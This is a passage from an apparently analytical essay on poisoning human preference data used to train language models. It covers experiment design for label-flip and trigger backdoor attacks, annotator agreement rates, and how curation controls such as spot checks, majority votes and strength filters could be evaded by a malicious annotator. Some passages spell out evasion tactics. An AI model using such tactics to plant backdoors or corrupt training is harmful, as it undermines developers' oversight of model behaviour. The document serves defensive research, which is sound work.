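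Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment without an attack. They trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on every annotator's label. On pairs with high agreement, the first model gave its higher-scoring response an average 79% chance of being preferred, compared with 67% for the second. Real disagreement thus lowers a reward model's confidence, as random flips do, but its effect on an attack remains untested.

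### Step 6: Add known noise before the attack

The experimenter flips a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the ordinary labels at random and repeats the attack at each level. Flipping a share q reduces the signal to 1 − 2q of its previous value, which is 80%, 60% or 40%. This holds for any ε, so the step doesn't require a good estimate of it. Researchers who attribute a weak or strong attack to noise after testing only one noise level have skipped this step.

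The experimenter has to add the noise before the attack because the errors in a public dataset predate any attacker. Adding 10% noise afterward would undo about a tenth of the planted flips.

Noise can also fall on the pairs that the attacker wants to flip. The simplest solution is to set those pairs aside and add noise only to the rest, so that the planted labels are the same at every noise level. This isolates the effect of the ordinary labels, but testing how well a real attacker would choose pairs from noisier data would require repeating the selection at each level.

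Random noise imitates real disagreement poorly, because real disagreement clusters in near-ties and often reflects taste. Cho and colleagues instead replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and chose the "winner" at random. This resembles a near-tie more closely than flipping the label on a clear pair does, but it leaves out biases that annotators share. To imitate those, the added errors would have to favour one trait, such as length.

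Another limitation is that adding noise can only make the data worse. The experimenter can plot the attack's effect against the remaining signal and extrapolate to error-free labels. If the signal is scaled so that the released data is at 1, error-free labels are at 1/(1 − 2ε). For an ε of 0.05, that is 1.1, close to the tested range of 0.4 to 1. For an ε of 0.25, it is 2, and the extrapolation is little more than a guess. On HH-RLHF, evidence about cleaner data has to come from pairs with better labels.

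### Step 7: Score on relabelled test pairs

Noisy test labels shrink the measured effect of an attack, so the last step is to replace them.

Suppose the released test labels have an ε of 25%, and taking the majority vote of three new annotators reduces it to 10%. A one-point loss in the model's true accuracy then lowers the score by 0.8 points instead of 0.5, so about 860 relabelled pairs are enough to detect a loss that would take 2,200 pairs with the original labels. The new annotators should not be the people who judged the training sample, because the same tastes would then influence both ε and the final score.

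Sampling error remains even with perfect labels. For a model that scores 73% on 2,200 test pairs, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,200) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points either way. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned 7B reward models scored 0.9 to 1.5 points *higher* than the unpoisoned one on prompts without the trigger. Differences of that size in single runs mean little.

Comparing two models on the same pairs can be more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. With 2,200 pairs, the margin of error for a small difference is about 1.3 points if the models disagree on 10% of the pairs and 1.9 points if they disagree on 20%. A paper that reports only the two accuracies omits the disagreement rate needed to calculate this margin.

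None of these margins includes variation between training runs. A larger test set makes the comparison of one pair of models more precise, but only training with more seeds can show whether another pair would give the same result.

### A complete design

A full experiment could combine four levels of added noise (0%, 10%, 20% and 30%) with four rates of targeted flips (0%, 1%, 3% and 5%) and train each combination with three seeds, for a total of 48 runs. Matched random flips at the three non-zero rates would add another 36.

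The invented numbers below show how to read the results. Each is the share of responses that contain the behaviour the attacker wants, averaged over three seeds.

| Added noise | No flips | 5% random flips | 5% targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 5% | 34% |
| 30% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

Four comparisons matter:

- The attack's total effect on the released data is 34 − 4 = 30 points. Random flips produce one of those points, so aiming the flips accounts for 29.
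- The effect of added noise without an attack is 6 − 4 = 2 points.
- The interaction is the attack's effect with added noise minus its effect without, or (46 − 6) − (34 − 4) = 10 points.
- A positive interaction means that noise strengthened the attack, and a negative one that noise weakened it.

Comparing 46% with 34% directly would give 12 points, because it includes the two points that noise adds without any attack.

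The interaction is the hardest of these to measure because it combines the chance variation of four averages. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, its 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the 10 points above could be due to chance. Using all 48 core runs on the four corner combinations, with 12 seeds each, would cut the margin to about 6 points, but it would remove the intermediate levels, which show whether the effect rises steadily or jumps at a threshold.

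The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The attack multiplies the odds of the target behaviour by about 12 without added noise and by 13 with it, so the interaction nearly disappears on the odds scale. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results. For accuracy on triggered prompts, the rescaled reversal measure is better than raw accuracy.

### What it costs

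Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 64,000 pairs in about 8 hours, using two RTX A6000 graphics cards. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. At that speed, the 48 core runs would take 16 days and the 36 random-flip controls another 12.

The high-agreement test adds 18 runs: two samples, under three conditions (no flips, random flips and targeted flips), with three seeds each. Each run uses only 4,413 pairs, so it should take about half an hour. This brings the total to 102 runs in about four weeks. Relabelling 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs with three annotators per pair requires 6,000 judgements. An experiment with PPO would take more compute, because it also trains a reward model.

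A reduced version keeps two noise levels (0% and 30%), three conditions (no flips, 5% random flips and 5% targeted flips) and three seeds. Its 18 runs take six days. It can still estimate all four effects, but it would detect only a large interaction. If this takes too much compute, using a smaller language model is better than using fewer seeds, since a single run per condition gives no measure of chance variation.

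A pilot experiment that trains a small model on frozen features needs little compute. Yang and colleagues used this approach to compare no attack, random flips and two kinds of chosen flips on 160,000 pairs, and the whole comparison took about two hours on an Apple M4 Max computer. An experimenter could use such a model to choose the flip rates and noise levels for the full experiment. The pilot can't replace the full experiment, because a model with a few hundred adjustable weights can't memorise individual labels as a large network can.

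### Has anyone run this experiment?

No published study appears to vary both existing label noise and poisoning and measure how they interact. Zhou and colleagues came closest by combining random label flips with adversarial ones. But they were studying how privacy protection affects robustness, so they did not measure or vary the errors that annotators had already made.

Other studies use parts of the design. Shen et al. and Chowdhury et al. randomly flipped labels in public data at several known rates, but neither combined the flips with a planted attack.

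Yang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three datasets at four flip rates with three seeds. Each larger attack included all the flips of the smaller ones, so any change between rates came from the extra flips alone. At a flip rate of 30%, the undefended policy moved by 0.120 on HH-RLHF and 0.071 on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF has noisier labels, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and attack targets, which could contribute to the gap. The sweep also had no matched random flips, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from label noise.

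### Reporting checklist

- The dataset release, the number of pairs and every filter.
- The estimate of ε, who relabelled the sample, how many pairs they judged and how often they agreed.
- The number of labels flipped, how the attack chose them and which pairs it could have chosen.
- The number of seeds, what each seed controls and the result of every run.
- Results for the unpoisoned models and the matched random flips, next to those for the attack.
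- Results with and without the trigger, if the attack uses one.
- The attack's effect at each level of added noise, on a scale chosen in advance.
- The number of test pairs, who labelled them and the margin of error.
- Any step left out, and the explanation it would have tested.

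## Judging whether a result carries over to curated production data

Companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic train their commercial models on preference labels that outsiders can't inspect. From what they have published, many of these labels come from managed annotators, who may have to pass a test, follow detailed guidelines or judge the same pairs as several colleagues. These controls are meant to lower ε, but they also change how many of the labels an attacker flips reach the training data. Experiments on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback don't model this second effect.

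### How often managed annotators agree

The best-documented workforce is the one behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors took no screening test and produced no training data, yet its members agreed 77.3% of the time.

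Screening therefore doesn't explain the higher figure, even though the test partly selected for agreement. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), the test compared candidates' rankings and flags for sensitive content with the researchers' own. People can match researchers on a test and still differ from one another on ordinary customer requests. The two groups may also have judged different responses.

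*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a safety dataset from Peking University, shows that agreement also depends on whose labels are compared. Its 70 annotators, chosen from about 200 candidates, had each matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test, but the researchers still rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. They then split the task so that annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking the answers. This raised agreement between researchers and annotators in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, that agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

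But in the larger of the two releases, annotators agreed with one another on only 62.4% of helpfulness preferences and 60.9% of harmlessness preferences. They agreed 81.7% of the time on the simpler question of whether an answer was safe. The quality checks may have covered mostly safety labels, or researchers who could see a label may have accepted choices they wouldn't have made themselves. Either way, agreement with a supervisor is a poor guide to ε for preference pairs.

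Yan, Lou and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan gave the same 209 pairs to trained in-house experts and to annotators hired from the general public (*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024). Both groups could call a tie. They gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Leaving out ties raised the two figures to 77% and 6.5%. These don't add up to 100%, so they probably leave out only the pairs that one particular group called ties. If so, the groups would have agreed on about 74% of pairs if every tie had been settled at random.

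The table converts these figures to ε the same way as for HH-RLHF. The lower limit assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and the upper limit assumes that some pairs are clear and the rest are labeled at random.

| Labels | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | Annotators with one another | 62% | 0.25 to 0.38 |
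| BeaverTails, harmlessness | Annotators with one another | 61% | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors | 73% | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors | 77% | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Baichuan | Experts and outside annotators | about 74%, adjusted for ties | 0.15 to 0.26 |

None of these groups has an ε near 0.06. The task may also partly explain why agreement was higher for InstructGPT than for HH-RLHF, since OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at once and could mark ties.

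### Agreement after filtering

The datasets with the highest reported agreement had the most filtering. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected ratings from at least three annotators per response. Chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465. Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, then clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and kept only the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five. Agreement rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still divided annotators. The released dataset leaves out about half of the annotations.

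Some of this rise comes automatically from keeping the three annotations that agree best. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always match, so keeping those three would turn pure chance into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's five-point scale. The clearer guidelines probably helped too, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the selection.

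The same caution applies to the 0.890 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for a later set of 40,476 pairs. They calculated it after removing outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs. Having new annotators judge a sample of the released pairs would give a better estimate of ε.

### What developers disclose

Chalkidis surveyed public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Most of the detail about annotators comes from reports published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI gave the number, location, age and education of InstructGPT's contractors, but Chalkidis found no further information about annotators in the company's reports on GPT-4 and later models. The Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents mention outside platforms that manage the people who choose between responses. The Llama 4 model card mentions a mixture of synthetic data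 and human data from vendors. The Gemma and Qwen documents don't explain how their developers hired or trained annotators.

Xu and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that major developers "virtually stopped" describing their annotators after 2022. That is slightly too strong, because Meta described the tests it gave Llama 2 annotators in 2023, though those tests may have applied only to people who wrote example responses. The latest models in the survey are GPT-5, Claude 4 and Qwen 3, so it does not cover models released in 2026. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, notes that even the available datasets don't reliably identify which annotator gave which label.

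Outsiders can't calculate the effect of an attack on a particular company's data because they don't know how many people judge each pair, how the company settles disagreements or how much of the data one annotator can reach. At best, they can work out what each control would do.

### Screening and spot checks

A screening test lowers ε if it removes careless annotators, but a malicious annotator can answer the test honestly and flip labels afterward. Ongoing checks are harder to evade. BeaverTails, for example, sampled at least 10% of each batch and required 90% agreement.

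Suppose a batch passes if the annotator agrees with the researchers on at least 90% of labels, and this annotator normally agrees on 92%. If the annotator flips 5% of labels at random, agreement falls to about 88%, so the batch would probably fail. But the annotator could flip about 2.4% and still reach 90% on average. A targeted attack might need no more flips than that, and the check would not distinguish them from ordinary disagreement.

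### One malicious annotator among three

Repeated labels offer more protection, but how much depends on the honest annotators. Suppose three people judge each pair, the majority decides, and one of them always votes for the worse response. The wrong label wins unless both honest annotators are right:

P(wrong label wins) = 1 − (1 − ε)²

If the honest annotators err independently on 25% of pairs, the wrong label wins about 44% of the time. If they err on 6%, it wins about 12% of the time. At 16%, the lower estimate for InstructGPT's screened contractors, it wins about 30% of the time.

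Some of those labels would have been wrong anyway. Three honest annotators would produce a wrong majority on 15.6% of pairs when ε is 0.25 and on 1.0% when it is 0.06. The malicious vote therefore adds 28 percentage points of error at the higher rate and 11 at the lower.

Existing label noise makes an attack look weaker when each pair has one label, but under a majority vote it gives the attacker the second vote they need. In the single-label case, an annotator who always picks the worse response adds 75 percentage points of error to their own pairs when ε is 0.25 and 94 points when ε is 0.06. The increase is smaller at the higher ε because an honest annotator would have mislabelled more of those pairs anyway.

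Asking for three labels per pair also means that each annotator labels more pairs. The next table shows the share of final labels that are wrong if 5% of annotators are malicious and the developer assigns pairs at random.

| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One label, no attack | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| One label, 5% malicious | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Increase | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Majority of three, no attack | 15.6% | 1.0% |
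| Majority of three, 5% malicious | 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Increase | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |

When honest annotators mislabel 25% of pairs (ε = 0.25), the majority vote improves the labels overall, but attackers add slightly more errors than they would with one label per pair. About 14% of the three-person panels include at least one attacker, and an honest annotator's mistake often gives the attacker a majority. When attackers are few, a vote of three reduces the errors they add only if honest annotators mislabel fewer than about 21% of pairs.

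This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard. If half the pairs are clear and annotators are evenly split on the other half, ε is still 0.25, but one malicious vote can never change the result on a clear pair. The wrong label then wins on 37.5% of the attacker's pairs, only 12.5 percentage points more than without an attack. The extra errors all fall on those evenly split pairs, where they do little harm to quality but can still help a targeted attack.

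Adding two more annotators whenever the first three disagree would further cut the malicious annotator's success rate, from 44% to 26% at an ε of 0.25 and from 12% to 2% at 0.06. HelpSteer2 used a similar rule, but only when helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. An attacker could avoid triggering it by shifting each score only slightly.

### Strength ratings and edits

*Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) report that Meta asked its annotators how much better the preferred response was. For Llama 3, Meta kept only the training pairs whose preferred response was rated "significantly better" or "better", which should lower ε by removing many near-ties. Anthropic applied a weaker version of this filter to HH-RLHF.

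A malicious annotator can get past a filter on preference strength by rating every flipped pair "significantly better". If the filter removes 40% of honest pairs and none of the attacker's, the poisoned share grows from 1% to 1.7%.

For Llama 2, Meta also used the ratings to add a margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The margin trains the model to produce a wider score gap when the annotator reports a stronger preference. If the model scores both responses equally, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.5 with no margin and 0.95 with a margin of 3. Exaggerating the preference strength on a flipped label would therefore nearly double the flip's effect on such a pair.

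Ratings can also vary by vendor. In HelpSteer3-Preference, judgements managed by Scale AI clustered around "better", while those managed by another vendor, Translated, clustered around no overall preference. Translated handled all the multilingual pairs, so the Llama 3 rule would discard more of those than of the English pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, but easier prompts could also explain the gap.

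Llama 3's annotators could also edit the preferred response. This gives an attacker more power than flipping a label does, because the attacker could write the behaviour they want into the text and have it ranked above both original responses.

### Dropping disputed pairs and relabelling with models

A stricter developer could keep only the pairs on which three annotators agree. At an ε of 0.25, this would discard 56% of the pairs and cut the error rate among the remaining labels to 3.6%. One malicious annotator could plant a wrong label only when the other two annotators made the same mistake, which would happen on about 6% of the malicious annotator's pairs.

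By disputing every pair in which a refusal beats a harmful answer, the attacker could still remove those pairs from their share of the training data without leaving any wrong labels. A later check of ε would not reveal the attack, so developers should also look at which pairs they discard and whose votes led to each removal.

Replacing human labels with a model's choices removes annotators' flips along with their mistakes, but introduces the model's own biases. It gives little protection if the model learnt from the poisoned labels. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, it matched Baichuan's experts on 64% and its outside annotators on 44%. They contrast the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, which is unfair to GPT-4 because its pairs were chosen mainly for having divided those groups.

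Relabelling only suspicious pairs is riskier still, as the tests of automatic cleaning showed.

### What curation can remove or overlook

Suppose 20% of annotators sincerely prefer the second response to a question of taste. With one label per pair, their choice appears in 20% of labels. A majority vote of three reduces that to 10%, and keeping only unanimous pairs reduces it to under 2%. Both methods lower ε, measured against the majority, without correcting any mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue that this erases legitimate differences and ask developers to release every annotator's choice.

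Shared guidelines can have a similar effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices, and 90.1% of the reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style. The paper treats this as a sign that the guidance worked. That may be true, but annotators who liked an answer for its length could also have learnt to call it "complete". If the guidelines favour the wrong quality, ε calculated from agreement will be too low.

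Filtering out unreliable annotators can also shift the labels in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The half of raters who varied less by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

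To see whether the inconsistent raters affected the results, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 changes when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine both tests. If it does, removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts. Using a random half of the raters would probably have changed some verdicts too, but the study didn't test this.

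The consistent raters also may not have been the better ones. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, and someone who notices the difference will vary their scores more than someone who rates the whole theme as dangerous. Repeated items are better evidence of inconsistency. In PRISM, the other dataset in the study, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Both datasets contain scores for single prompts or responses, so none of these figures is an ε for preference pairs.

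The study still matters for poisoning because it suggests that unreliable labels can be biased in one direction, which random flips don't reproduce. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen it out by selecting annotators on those traits. They recommend showing annotators 5–8% of items twice to expose careless ones, but an attacker who always prefers the longer answer would pass this check. The researchers leave open whether filtering by consistency improves reward models.

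### What should carry over

The table compares results from HH-RLHF, or from other public data with a similar noise level, to those expected on curated labels, assuming curation has lowered ε.

| Finding on public data | Should it carry over? | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy can miss a triggered attack | Yes | Little, because ordinary test pairs lack the trigger |
| Flips with a shared aim do more than random flips | Yes, though the size may differ | Unclear |
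| Random flips at rate p shrink the label signal by 2p | Yes, if p counts flips in the final labels | Absolute damage will be larger than public data suggest |
| An attack lowers measured accuracy by a given amount | No | Public data understate the loss, because their test labels are noisier |
| Error detectors find mostly ordinary mistakes | Less so | Planted flips will form a larger share of flagged labels |
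| An attack needs a fixed share of poisoned data, such as 5% | No | Depends on whether the share counts final labels or annotators |

A flipped label that reaches the training data should usually do more damage when the other labels are accurate, so experiments on public data probably underestimate the harm per flip in curated production data. This is less certain for targeted attacks, because a clear and consistent signal from the other labels may also counteract them.

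Public data probably overstate the harm that one annotator can do, particularly in a large workforce. About 20 people produced 80% of HH-RLHF, an average of 4% each, so one of them could have come close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators and an average of 3.41 per sample, so the average annotator saw about 0.34% of the samples. If a malicious annotator's votes set the final label 30% of the time, that annotator would mislabel only about 0.1% of the dataset.

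The task format can increase an annotator's influence. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, so one dishonest ranking could reverse as many as 36 comparisons. Experiments that flip pairs independently don't capture this.

Trigger attacks also depend on who writes the prompts. Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts, so a malicious annotator could have added a trigger. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, so a labeller who only ranked responses could not have added one.

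Researchers could study these differences without access to a company's data. MultiPref and the updated HelpSteer2 include individual annotators' choices, so an experimenter could change a few annotators' votes to simulate an attack, apply the developer's voting and filtering rules, and then train the model. The result would show how many malicious annotators an attack needs, which can't be determined from the flip rate of the final labels.
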